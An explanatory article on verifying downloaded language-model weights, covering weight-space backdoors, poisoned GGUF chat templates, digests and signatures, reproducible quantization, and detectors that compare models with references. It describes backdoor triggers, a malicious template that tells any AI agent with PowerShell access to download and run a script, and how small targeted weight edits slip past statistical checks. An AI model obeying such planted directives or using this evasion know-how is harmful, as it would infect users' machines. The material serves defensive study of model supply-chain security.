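# Checking the weights of downloaded machine-learning models, and why small targeted edits can pass

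## What a downloaded model contains and what an attacker can change

A large language model is a program that produces text by doing arithmetic on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on a batch of text, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions, then repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. Some companies keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computer, alter it and share the altered version. Much of this exchange happens on Hugging Face, a public hosting site. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all of the site's public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and counted 3,273,389. Anyone with an account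 can upload a model, so a person who downloads one has to trust a stranger or find some way to check the file.

### Weights, checkpoints and adapters

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, usually a few dozen. Text passes through the layers as lists of numbers, which each layer mostly multiplies by weight matrices, rectangular tables of weights. Four of a layer's matrices (Q, K, V and O, for query, key, value and output) carry out attention, the step that moves information between words. Two or three larger matrices carry out the feed-forward step, which processes each word separately. Each row of a matrix produces one number of the result. Researchers call a row of the first feed-forward matrix, together with the number it produces, a neuron.

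A checkpoint is a file, or a set of files, that stores all of a model's weights at one moment. Hugging Face's *safetensors* documentation describes a simple format for one. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists the name, shape, number type and position of every tensor (an array of numbers, such as a matrix). The raw numbers follow the header, and the format allows no gaps between them.

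Most people start from a published base model rather than training one from scratch. They either train it further on their own data, which produces a fine-tune, or make a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that leaves the base model frozen. For a weight matrix W, the adapter supplies two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. The product BA is the weight difference, written ΔW. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, needs only 131,072 numbers to change W, less than 1% as many as W holds.

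A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) give the example of an adapter that prints "HACKED" whenever it meets the token "cf" and otherwise behaves normally. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) They created their backdoors by poisoning between 1% and 5% of the training data. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose such an adapter because the tester doesn't know the trigger. This is the main reason to inspect the weights without running the model.

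### Code, templates and weights

An attacker can alter the weights or other parts of a download, and the weights may be the least convenient part for ordinary criminals to change.

Code is easier for an attacker to tamper with than weights. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes as effectively a list of instructions the computer follows when it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction to run any program. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still described pickle as a danger to people who download public models. Safetensors files avoid this danger because they contain no executable content, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page. But a repository can also hold other files. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that a fake copy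 of an OpenAI release, downloaded over 200,000 times in May 2026, included a script called loader.py that fetched password-stealing malware. In a November 2026 campaign described in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a configuration file pointed the loading software to the attacker's Python code, which ran before the software had read any weights. Five hours later, the same account posted a "model" that contained no weights.

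A less obvious target is the chat template, a small program that runs before every reply and turns the conversation, with its separate speakers, into the single string of text that a language model takes as input. In GGUF, the usual single-file format for running models at home, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes fewer than ten lines of the template and leaves the weights identical. When the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase, the altered template adds an instruction to the start of the text. Otherwise, it produces exactly the same text as the original. Across eighteen models, triggered templates cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable loss on other inputs.

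Düzgün's scan found criminals using both methods. Out of the 3,273,389 repositories it turned up five malicious models, all in GGUF format and from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads between them by 27 November. (Those are downloads and not people, and nobody knows how many machines were infected.)

- An account named Mir2k had published two of them, each with a Windows trojan appended after the last tensor. Programs that run GGUF files read only the byte ranges that the header lists, so the extra bytes had no effect on loading or on the model's answers. Mir2k uploaded the files with clean templates and swapped the templates on 26 November. The new ones told the model to open every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. A user who ran that line would unpack the trojan and start it.
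- An account named timdedid had published the other three. If the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system directive ordering any AI agent with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it.

Hugging Face says on its *Malware Scanning* page that it scans every file at each upload, but ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. Checks on the weights would also have missed the malware, because the payloads lay outside the tensors and didn't affect any statistic computed from them. Düzgün's tool removes the malware and rebuilds each file with its weights unchanged.

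Conversely, the scan looked for poisoned templates and hidden bytes, so its count of five doesn't measure how many public models have backdoors in their weights. Such backdoors can be small. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, altered roughly 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion weights, or about 0.0002%, in a procedure that took 332 seconds. Afterwards, the trigger made the model print a short marker, while on eight ordinary prompts its most likely next token matched the original model's at every position tested. Eight prompts is a small sample, and Tanveer doesn't claim it proves that the two models agree everywhere. An attacker can make such a change through training or compute it directly with model-editing methods.

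### Singular values and norms

Singular values describe how large a change to a matrix is and what shape it has. Take the matrix M with top row (1, 1) and bottom row (0, 1). It sends the point (x, y) to (x + y, y), which slants a square grid sideways. *We Recommend a Singular Value Decomposition* (Austin, 2009) uses a slant of this kind to show that every matrix keeps some grid of perpendicular lines perpendicular. For M, it is the square grid turned by about 58.28 degrees. M stretches lengths by a factor of 1.618 along one of that grid's directions and shrinks them by a factor of 0.618 along the other. These factors are the singular values of M, σ₁ and σ₂, and together they form its spectrum.

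The calculation is short. Multiply M by its transpose (the matrix flipped about its diagonal) to get MᵀM, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The eigenvalues of that matrix, its own stretching factors, are 2.618 and 0.382, and their square roots are the singular values. The full decomposition reads

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ

where v₁ and v₂ are the two perpendicular input directions, and u₁ and u₂ are the directions in which they come out. Each term takes the part of the input that lies along one v, scales it by σ, and sends it out along the matching u. A matrix with thousands of rows and columns has thousands of such terms, sorted from the strongest to the weakest.

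The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Austin gives the example of a black-and-white picture of 15 by 25 pixels. The picture is a matrix of 375 numbers, but it has only three nonzero singular values, so 123 numbers are enough to rebuild it. LoRA adapters save space in the same way.

Work on weights often uses two measures of a matrix's size. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which for M is √3, or 1.732. The same calculation on the singular values gives the same answer. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 1.618. The two norms are close for a small matrix but can be far apart for a large one. If a matrix has 4,096 singular values all equal to 1, its spectral norm is 1 and its Frobenius norm is 64.

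An aggregate spectral statistic summarizes the whole spectrum in one number. One example is the largest singular value's share of the sum, which for M is 1.618 / 2.236, or 72%. An inspector can compute such a statistic for a full weight matrix W or for the difference ΔW. To get ΔW from a complete model, the inspector must have the original and subtract it. A LoRA adapter is already the difference, so it requires no subtraction.

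### How often a check is wrong

A statistic becomes a check once somebody picks a threshold and flags every model beyond it. The true-positive rate is the share of tampered models that the check flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Moving the threshold to catch more tampered models tends to flag more clean ones too. For example, Tanveer's scanner, which combines an analysis of the weights with tests that run the model, labelled four of five backdoored models BACKDOORED and the fifth SUSPICIOUS, but it also labelled all seventeen clean models SUSPICIOUS. Flagging only the models labelled BACKDOORED gives a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of zero, while flagging both labels raises both rates to 100%.

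The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes a check's performance over all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. Tanveer's labels have an AUC of 0.9, because the tampered model ranks higher in 68 of the 85 possible pairs and ties in the other 17. Despite this high AUC, no threshold on those labels catches the fifth backdoor without flagging every other model too.

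The AUC also doesn't reflect how rare tampered models are, which matters a great deal for screening. Suppose 10,000 adapters include 10 tampered ones, and a check catches all 10. With a false-positive rate of 2%, it also flags about 200 of the 9,990 clean adapters, so a flagged adapter has less than a 5% chance of being bad. Someone then has to examine 210 adapters closely or start ignoring the alarms. The table repeats this calculation for lower false-positive rates. Its last column shows how many clean models a check must process without a false alarm before one can say, with 95% confidence, that its false-positive rate is no higher than stated.

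| False-positive rate | False alarms among 9,990 clean adapters | Chance that a flagged adapter is bad | Clean test models needed, with no false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 5% | about 150 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 17% | about 600 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50% | about 3,000 |

Most published tests are too small to show whether a detector reaches the lower rows of the table. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report no false positives, but they had only 50 clean test adapters for each of three model families. Zero false positives in 50 is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. They trained a separate detector for each family, but even pooling all 150 adapters would lower that limit only to about 2%.

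False positives become a bigger problem when checking a whole hosting site. If tampered weights were as rare as the malware in Düzgün's scan, five in 3.27 million, a check with a 2% false-positive rate would flag about 65,000 clean repositories along with the five tampered ones.

### Three questions about a file

Someone vetting a download may want to know any of three things, and the answer to one doesn't supply the others.

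A digital signature or a digest (a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes) can show whether a file is the one the publisher released, but not whether the publisher is honest. Hugging Face says that signing an upload guarantees where a file came from, not that it is safe. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories involved by 29 November, but a timdedid model was still available from Ollama, another distributor. Its digest exactly matched that of the malicious file, so it was an authentic copy of malware.

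To tell whether a model has been changed from a known original, an inspector needs that original, or at least a good idea of what untampered models of the kind look like. Very often the model will have been changed, because every fine-tune differs from its base model, and so does every quantized copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits. One of Mir2k's two models was labeled "abliterated", meaning that somebody had edited its weights to stop it refusing requests. Comparing it with the original would presumably have found that edit, which was already disclosed in the name, but missed the trojan at the end of the file.

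*Is the change harmful?* The person downloading the model most wants an answer to this question, and it is the hardest of the three to answer from numbers alone. Tanveer describes a gap between authenticating where a checkpoint came from and establishing how it will behave in a particular deployment. Measuring ΔW narrows that gap by showing where the weights differ and by how much, but it doesn't establish what the difference does when the model runs or whether anyone would object to it.

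## Exact-match checks and what quantization does to them

The simplest way to check a download is to confirm that it matches a file the user has reason to trust, byte for byte. The user doesn't need a second copy of that file, only its digest.

### How a digest works

SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest. It pads the file, adds the file's length at the end, and cuts the result into 64-byte blocks. It then mixes the blocks one at a time into a 256-bit state that starts at a fixed value, using 64 rounds of additions, shifts and logical operations for each block. The state after the last block is the digest, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters.

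A change to one block changes the state, which carries over into every later block. The letters "b" and "c" differ by a single bit in the standard text encoding, but their SHA-256 digests begin 3e23e816 and 2e7d2c03. The digests differ in 120 of 256 bits, about as many as two random numbers would.

The size of an edit therefore doesn't affect whether a digest check catches it. Flipping the last bit of a weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, changes that weight by less than 1% but gives the file an entirely different digest. Tanveer's backdoor in Phi-2 would also change the digest. The check relies on it being infeasible to construct a different file with the same digest. An edit made without regard to the digest has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of leaving it unchanged.

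A digest mismatch doesn't show how much has changed. Correcting a typo in a file's metadata changes the digest as completely as replacing the whole model. mlab-sh's *assay*, a small open-source scanner, partly avoids this by computing a digest for each tensor and another for the whole list. The list's digest stays the same when somebody renames or repacks the file.

The user also needs a source for the expected digest. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes a command, `hf cache verify`, that compares downloaded files with the checksums on the site. The command detects files that changed after they left the site, but if an attacker uploads a tampered model, the site's checksums will match the tampered files. Tanveer points out that what a checksum shows about a file's origin depends on how the user authenticates the checksum.

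### How a signature ties the digest to a publisher

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, which anyone can check with the public key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to do this for models, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation. Signing and checking take four steps:

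1. The publisher's software computes a digest for every file in the release and lists them in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with the private key and saves the result as a separate file, leaving the model's own files as they were.
3. The user's software checks the signature on the manifest with the public key.
4. It recomputes the digests of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

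The user still has to know whose key it is. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lets publishers sign with an ordinary login instead of looking after a key for years. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the signer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft and receives short-lived credentials linked to that account. Anyone verifying the model must specify the account and provider they expect, because an attacker can produce a valid signature for a tampered model using their own account. Sigstore also records each signing in a public log that allows new entries but not deletions, so publishers who monitor it can spot signatures someone else made in their name.

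Signatures and digests don't help if the model was bad before the publisher signed it. Google (2025) says users can trust a signed model provided that nobody has compromised the infrastructure that trained it. A publisher whose training data contained a backdoor would sign the backdoored weights in good faith, and every digest would match. Something similar happened to ordinary software in the SolarWinds attack. According to HiddenLayer, the tampered libraries went unnoticed for months, partly because they carried a valid digital signature.

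A signature also covers only the files in the manifest. The OMS format can cover all of a model's files, but *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign only some, such as the weights, and expect people to edit the templates and configuration files. An attacker could then alter the chat template, as in the attacks by Fogel and colleagues, without invalidating the signature.

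### How many publishers sign

Several large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announces signatures for all of the company's Command models on Hugging Face. IBM provides signatures for its Granite models but calls signing an experimental feature that may change.

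Hugging Face offers a different kind of signature, on the individual uploads (commits) that make up a repository's history. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that Git, which records this history, controls who can upload but doesn't check the author's name, so anyone can make a commit under another person's name, such as Elon Musk's. If users sign their commits and add their public key to their account, the site marks the commits "Verified". The badge links a commit to an account, but that account may be malicious.

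Signing still seems to be rare on Hugging Face. The developer of *modelvet*, a tool that looks for OMS signatures, describes them as "essentially unadopted on Hugging Face today", though this is one developer's impression rather than a measurement. Adoption is more advanced in ordinary software. Sigstore lists three of the main sources of software packages, Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central, as having adopted its signed records between May 2024 and January 2025.

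Unsigned provenance records, which describe where a model came from, are also patchy. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face named a base model and 7.1% named their training datasets. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) generated standard component lists from information on the site for models that showed signs of reuse. The lists averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the part drawn from model cards, the descriptions that uploaders write, scored below 20. For many models, a user therefore can't tell which original to compare the weights with, and when a model card does name one, the user has to trust the uploader.

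### The copy that people actually run

Publishers sign only their own files, and many people run other versions of the model. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 GB at 16 bits per weight and roughly 4 GB at 4 bits, so people with ordinary computers tend to download a quantized copy, usually made by a third party. The original publisher's signature doesn't apply to this copy, because quantization rewrites nearly every byte.

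A signature from the person who made the copy would only show who made it, and someone who adds a backdoor while quantizing can sign the result just as validly. To connect the copy to the original, a verifier has to repeat the quantization and check whether the digests match. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 recorded the information needed to do this. Two had no GGUF weights and were excluded, and none of the other 198 recorded all of it.

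That count is zero partly because the GGUF format has no field for the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and settings used to build the quantizing program. No file could therefore have passed on its metadata alone. Nineteen model cards did give the version of llama.cpp, the program most people use to make GGUF files. The original weights and calibration data were available for as many as 148 of the repositories.

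A better guide is what happened when Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild some of the files. They chose four repositories from one publisher, bartowski, who discloses more than most, and tried to reproduce two files from each, a 4-bit version called Q4_K_M and an 8-bit version called Q8_0. With only the information on the model cards, they could reproduce one file of the eight. Two details turned out to be missing:

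- **The recipe.** "Q4_K_M" is the name of a preset, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the preset does. For the smallest model, on a computer with an x86 processor, 260 of 335 tensors matched without the exact recipe and all 335 matched with it. A verifier can read the recipe from the published file.
- **A compiler setting** that affects how the program rounds numbers.

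With both details supplied, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86. The eighth came from an older version of llama.cpp that also adapts to the processor it runs on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations for that file, but none produced a match.

Calibration also makes quantized models harder to reproduce. Before quantizing, many people run the model on sample text to estimate which weights matter most, and save the estimates in a file. Liu and Tsai recomputed one of these files from the same text with the stated version of the program. None of its 186 entries matched exactly, though they typically differed by only about 0.005%. Quantizing with the recomputed file instead of the published one changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors, so publishers have to supply the exact file for others to reproduce their work.

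### Why two honest builds differ

The same program can produce different files from the same weights when it runs on a different kind of processor. This isn't because the program is random. Liu and Tsai ran each of sixteen setups ten times, and each setup gave the same file every time.

The differences between the Arm and x86 results come from rounding. To calculate a × b + c, a computer can round the product before adding c, or it can do both in a single fused step and round once at the end. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. Rounding it to 5.61 before subtracting gives 0.01, whereas the fused step gives 0.0088. Real programs keep many more digits, so the difference is usually tiny. The default builds used the fused step on Arm processors but not on x86.

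Quantization can turn this tiny discrepancy into different stored weights. The 4-bit format divides the weights into blocks and gives each block a scale. It stores each weight as a small whole number, called a code, and the program recovers the weight by multiplying the code by the scale and sometimes applying an offset. To choose the scale, the program tries several candidates and keeps the one that reproduces the original weights most closely. When two candidates are nearly tied, the rounding can determine which one it keeps.

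Suppose a block has a scale of 0.0100 and one of its weights has the code 3, so the weight is 0.0300. If another computer calculates a scale of 0.0101, the weight becomes 0.0303. If someone tampers with the file by raising the code from 3 to 4, the weight becomes 0.0400, a much larger change. The two statistics that Liu and Tsai tested depend on this difference in size.

### Telling honest differences from tampering

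If untampered copies of a model can differ, a mismatched digest doesn't prove tampering. Liu and Tsai wanted to know whether a verifier could still distinguish tampered copies from untampered ones by the size of the differences in their weights. They subtracted one copy's weights from another's and divided each difference by σ, the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor.

In a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, switching the compiler setting changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014σ. Moving a code by one step typically changed its weight by 0.27σ, about twenty times as much. The two groups overlapped only slightly.

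The *tail statistic* is the share of weights that differ by more than 0.1σ. Between honest builds it ranged from 0.018% to 0.19%, depending on which two environments Liu and Tsai compared. With a threshold of 0.19%, it flagged every model in which they had moved at least 0.2% of the codes by one step at random positions. It did not flag the one honest file they had held back for testing, but one file is very little evidence about false positives.

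A tail count can't detect a handful of very large edits, so Liu and Tsai added a *maximum statistic*, the largest single difference in the model. Honest builds reached at most 2.36σ. When they moved one weight's code as far as it would go, the maximum came out between 2.40σ and 2.52σ, and five such edits brought it to at least 2.57σ. The statistic could therefore distinguish a single altered weight among more than a billion from the honest builds they tested. But the gap between 2.36σ and 2.40σ is narrow, and the lower figure comes from six pairs of builds of one model family, so another compiler or processor could push an honest build past 2.40σ.

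Small edits are much easier to hide. The model has about 1.1 billion weights in the 4-bit format. A verifier who knows which two environments are involved, but can't recreate the publisher's build, has to accept differences in about 0.02% of them, so roughly 200,000 one-step edits at random positions could pass. A verifier who has to allow for all five pairs of environments used to set the threshold would miss about 2 million. The number grows as the list of plausible environments gets longer, and an attacker who knows the check can hide more edits by choosing where to put them.

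These figures measure how much tampering could go unnoticed, not how much harm it could do. Changing 200,000 weights at random is unlikely to give an attacker anything useful. Tanveer's backdoor needed only about 5,600 changes, but Tanveer chose them for their effect and didn't limit each one to a single quantization step.

Liu and Tsai also tried an edit aimed at a particular output. On two of three test prompts, it made the model choose the next word they wanted while staying below the thresholds of both statistics. On the third, it didn't change the answer. Three prompts are too few to show how often such edits work, but the two successes show that a model can pass the check even after someone has deliberately changed its behaviour. The statistics measure how many weights have changed and by how much, and a well-chosen edit may need only small changes to a few weights.

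### Rebuilding the file exactly

Liu and Tsai conclude that verifiers should eliminate the differences instead of trying to judge them. They borrow the idea from reproducible builds, a software practice in which independent people compile the same source code and check that they get identical programs. Over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux operating system, now pass this test. Many of the obstacles in Debian were incidental details, such as dates and folder names, that programmers could standardize. In quantized models the differences are in the weights themselves, so either the build has to avoid them or the publisher has to record the environment that produced them.

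When Liu and Tsai turned off the fused step, x86 and Arm computers produced identical files for all four quantization types in their main test. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 10.750 with the step off and 10.744 with it on, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With an earlier version of llama.cpp, however, two 8-bit files still differed on Arm in how they stored blocks of zeros. A proposal to turn the step off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

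Under the proposed scheme, the person who quantizes a model signs a manifest that identifies the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the build environment and the other parts of the file, including the chat template. Independent rebuilders repeat the quantization and record in a public log whether their digests match. Ordinary users only need to look up the result. If every honest build gives the same file, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose any edit made during quantization, however small or well aimed, and there are no false positives.

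Rebuilding only a random sample of the file takes less work but is a poor way to find small edits. If an attacker has altered m of the file's N blocks and the verifier checks k at random, the chance of missing every altered block is at most e^(−km/N). A 95% chance of finding at least one therefore takes about 3N/m checks. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If 100 of them have been altered, the verifier needs to check about 810,000 blocks, or 3% of the file. If only one has been altered, the verifier has to check 95% of the file. Even a small sample may require downloading all 14 GB of the original weights, because a single digest of the original can't authenticate separate pieces of it.

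Someone with enough disk space can verify the signature on the original weights and quantize them at home instead of relying on rebuilders. Both approaches still depend on the original weights being sound. Other researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare full-precision weights that behave normally until somebody quantizes them. Rebuilders who quantize those weights honestly would all get the same malicious file and report a match. Liu and Tsai ran the published code for one of these attacks on a model with half a billion weights and didn't get it to work, but they treat the threat as real and outside what rebuilding can detect. Rebuilding also can't detect a maliciously chosen calibration file, because the manifest records which file the quantizer used but not whether it was safe.

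## What a suspect model can be compared with

An inspector can check a quantized copy by rebuilding it, because an honest copy has only one correct set of weights. This doesn't work for a fine-tune, whose maker changed the weights on purpose, and a digest can't show whether the change is the one advertised. The inspector therefore has to compare the weights with a reference that isn't identical, and the available reference determines what the comparison can show.

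### Four kinds of reference

| Reference | What the inspector must hold | What the inspector must trust | What a comparison can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact original | The original checkpoint | The original's publisher, and the claim that the suspect came from it | Which weights changed, and by how much |
| Benign fine-tunes of the same base | Enough of them to show their usual range | That they are clean, and that an honest version of the suspect would resemble them | Whether the change is unusual |
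| A labelled set of clean and tampered models | Many examples of both | The labels, and that the attacker used a method like those in the set | Which group the suspect resembles more |
| None | Only the suspect | That tampering makes one part of a model unlike the rest | Whether some part looks odd |

Suppose someone downloads a chat model from Hugging Face. The uploader says it is Llama-2-7b, a public model from Meta, with further training on private conversations.

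The user can also download Llama-2-7b and subtract its weights from the suspect model's. The difference, ΔW, will be nonzero across many matrices, as the uploader's description implies. If the uploader also planted a backdoor, ΔW is the sum of the legitimate and malicious changes, and subtraction alone doesn't separate them. The user doesn't have the training conversations. Someone who did could repeat the training to estimate the legitimate change, but only roughly, because the result also depends on the settings and the random order of the data.

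Other fine-tunes of Llama-2-7b are easy to find. The user can measure how much each one's weights differ from the base model's and check whether the suspect's differ unusually much. But strangers made those models too, and some may have backdoors. A model nobody has tampered with may also stand out because its training data was unusual.

A labelled set is harder to get, and the user would probably have to make one. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues needed 500 labelled adapters to build the detector for each base model, and each adapter changed only the four attention matrices of a single layer. Making hundreds of full fine-tunes of a 7-billion-weight model would take far more computation. The tampered adapters in their set used only two triggers, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", so the detector might not detect other kinds of backdoor.

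TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, tested detectors on labelled sets of models for several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that computes simple statistics of a model's weights and passes them to a classifier. Its AUC was 0.99 in two rounds on malware-detection models but 0.72 in a third. It was 0.95 on language models and 0.75 on models that locate objects in images. Detection became less accurate as models grew. One likely reason is that a larger model yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled examples, though Reese and colleagues caution that the models also differed in design.

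Without a reference, the user can only look for oddities inside the file, such as a layer whose statistics are unlike those of its neighbours. Layers of an untampered model also differ from one another, so an odd layer is a reason to look closer but only weak evidence of tampering.

### How much honest models differ

Any statistical check has to allow for benign variation, the differences among honest models, which can be large. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar eight fine-tunes of Llama-2-7b were to their base. The scores ranged from 99.99% for WizardMath-7b to 96.79% for Llama2-ko-7b, a Korean version. Both models are honest, but the Korean one fell short of 100% by about 300 times as much.

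Longer training moves weights further. Cosine similarity measures how closely two models' weights, each treated as one long list of numbers, point in the same direction. It is 1 for the same direction and about 0 for unrelated lists. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a cosine similarity to Llama-2-7b of 0.9986 for Vicuna, a chat model, but only 0.5052 for Llemma, a model for mathematics. Image generators also vary widely in how far fine-tuning moves them from their base model. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compares them by their pictures instead of their weights, and finds that SDXL is as far from a version of itself fine-tuned on photographs as it is from SD1.5, a different base model.

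The wider this spread, the more a check has to let through. Suppose clean fine-tunes score 10 on average on some statistic, with a standard deviation of 2, and an inspector flags anything more than three standard deviations above the average, which means any score above 16. An edit that raises a typical model's score from 10 to 11 would pass. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the threshold would be 10.6 and the check would flag the same edit.

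The number of references also limits how low the false-positive rate can go. A clean suspect from the same population as n clean references has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring higher than all of them. An inspector who flags only suspects that score higher than every reference therefore has a false-positive rate of 2% with 49 references, and needs 999 to reduce it to 0.1%. These rates don't hold if the suspect comes from a different population, as a Korean fine-tune does when all the references are English.

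With a labelled set, the inspector can also use the tampered examples to set the threshold. When the clean and tampered scores don't overlap, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues put the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest tampered one. A backdoor weaker than any in the set could score below that threshold. Their test also gives little evidence of how the detector would score clean adapters from other datasets, because the clean adapters in the test all came from four datasets they had already used to build the detector.

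### Checking an update against the previous version

A company that updates its own model has much better references for comparison than someone who downloads a stranger's. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) describes MIST, a check designed for a company that trusts its current version but not all of the new data, which an attacker may have poisoned.

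MIST uses "spectra", but these aren't singular values. They are histograms of pre-activations, the numbers that a layer computes before the model applies its next nonlinear step. Getting them means running the model on data. The check has four steps:

1. Simulate honest updates. Split the original training data in half, train a new model on one half and fine-tune it on the other. Pasini and colleagues did this 15 times.
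2. Run each model on clean test images before and after its update. For each class, such as "cat", collect the pre-activations from the images that the model puts in that class and make a histogram of them.
3. Measure the distance between the two histograms for each class. With ten classes, each update yields a list of ten distances.
4. Make the same list, x, for the real update, and calculate how far it lies from the simulated ones:

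D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the simulated lists, and Σ describes how much the distances vary and how they vary together. If the distances follow a normal distribution, a clean update with ten classes should produce a D² above 29.6 only one time in a thousand. MIST flags any update whose D² exceeds that threshold.

Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on ResNet18, a small image classifier, with four datasets: everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN), traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces (CelebA). They used eight attacks, whose triggers ranged from a visible patch to a slight warping of the image. After one update, accuracy averaged 0.95. MIST flagged none of the 40 clean models and missed 34 of the 320 tampered ones, 23 of them trained on faces.

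Three older detectors averaged between 0.64 and 0.75 on the same models. But they examine a model without comparing it with a clean predecessor, so some of MIST's lead probably comes from having a better reference.

The researchers then added one more round of honest fine-tuning before the test but kept the old simulated updates as the reference. Average accuracy fell to 0.89, mainly because of false positives. The column headings in their table for this experiment seem to be in the wrong order, but the order that fits the stated accuracies gives six false positives among the 40 clean models, or 15%, when the threshold should allow 0.1%. Because one extra honest update was enough to make the reference out of date, Pasini and colleagues suggest simulating the updates again whenever new clean data becomes available.

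Besides the two sets of weights, MIST needs the original training data, clean test data, a small clean sample of the new data, and enough computing power to train the model from scratch many times. The user with the chat model has none of these. Meta hasn't released the training data for Llama-2-7b, and training even one such model from scratch is far beyond an ordinary user's means.

### Tracing a model to its base

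That user at least knows which base model the uploader claims to have used. Hugging Face doesn't verify such claims, as *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out, but a lineage fingerprint can help test them. This fingerprint is a summary of a model's weights that changes little during fine-tuning but differs between models trained separately.

Researchers developed these fingerprints mainly to catch developers who pass off somebody else's model as their own. In July 2025, for example, an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. A simple statistic of the two models' attention matrices had a correlation of 0.927 across layers, whereas the correlation for unrelated models was usually between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the connection.

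A copier can disguise the weights without changing what the model does. Attention uses Q and K only through their product, so doubling every number in Q and halving every number in K leaves the model's answers the same but doubles the singular values of Q. Wang and colleagues' method, GhostSpec, avoids this problem by taking the singular values of two products, Q with K and V with O. It keeps the largest values in each layer, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and compares the two models layer by layer.

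Wang and colleagues tested GhostSpec on 63 pairs of models, some related and some not. Its two versions reached F1 scores of 0.987 and 0.973. (F1 combines the share of reported matches that are right with the share of related pairs that the method finds, and its maximum is 1.) These scores are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose each version's threshold to maximise F1 on the same 63 pairs.

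AWM, the method of Zeng and colleagues, compares the matrices more directly. It first matches up the columns of the two models' word embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, to undo any reordering or change of sign. It then compares the Q and K matrices using a similarity measure that rotation and rescaling don't affect. On 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs it had an AUC of 1.0, and no unrelated pair scored above 1.5%. It also matched a coding model to its base after the coding model had been trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens.

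In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026) reduce each matrix to a single number that describes how quickly its largest singular values fall, then compare how this number changes from layer to layer. The method matched 126 of 128 derived models to the right base out of eight. It always picks the most similar of the eight, so it can't show that a model comes from none of them.

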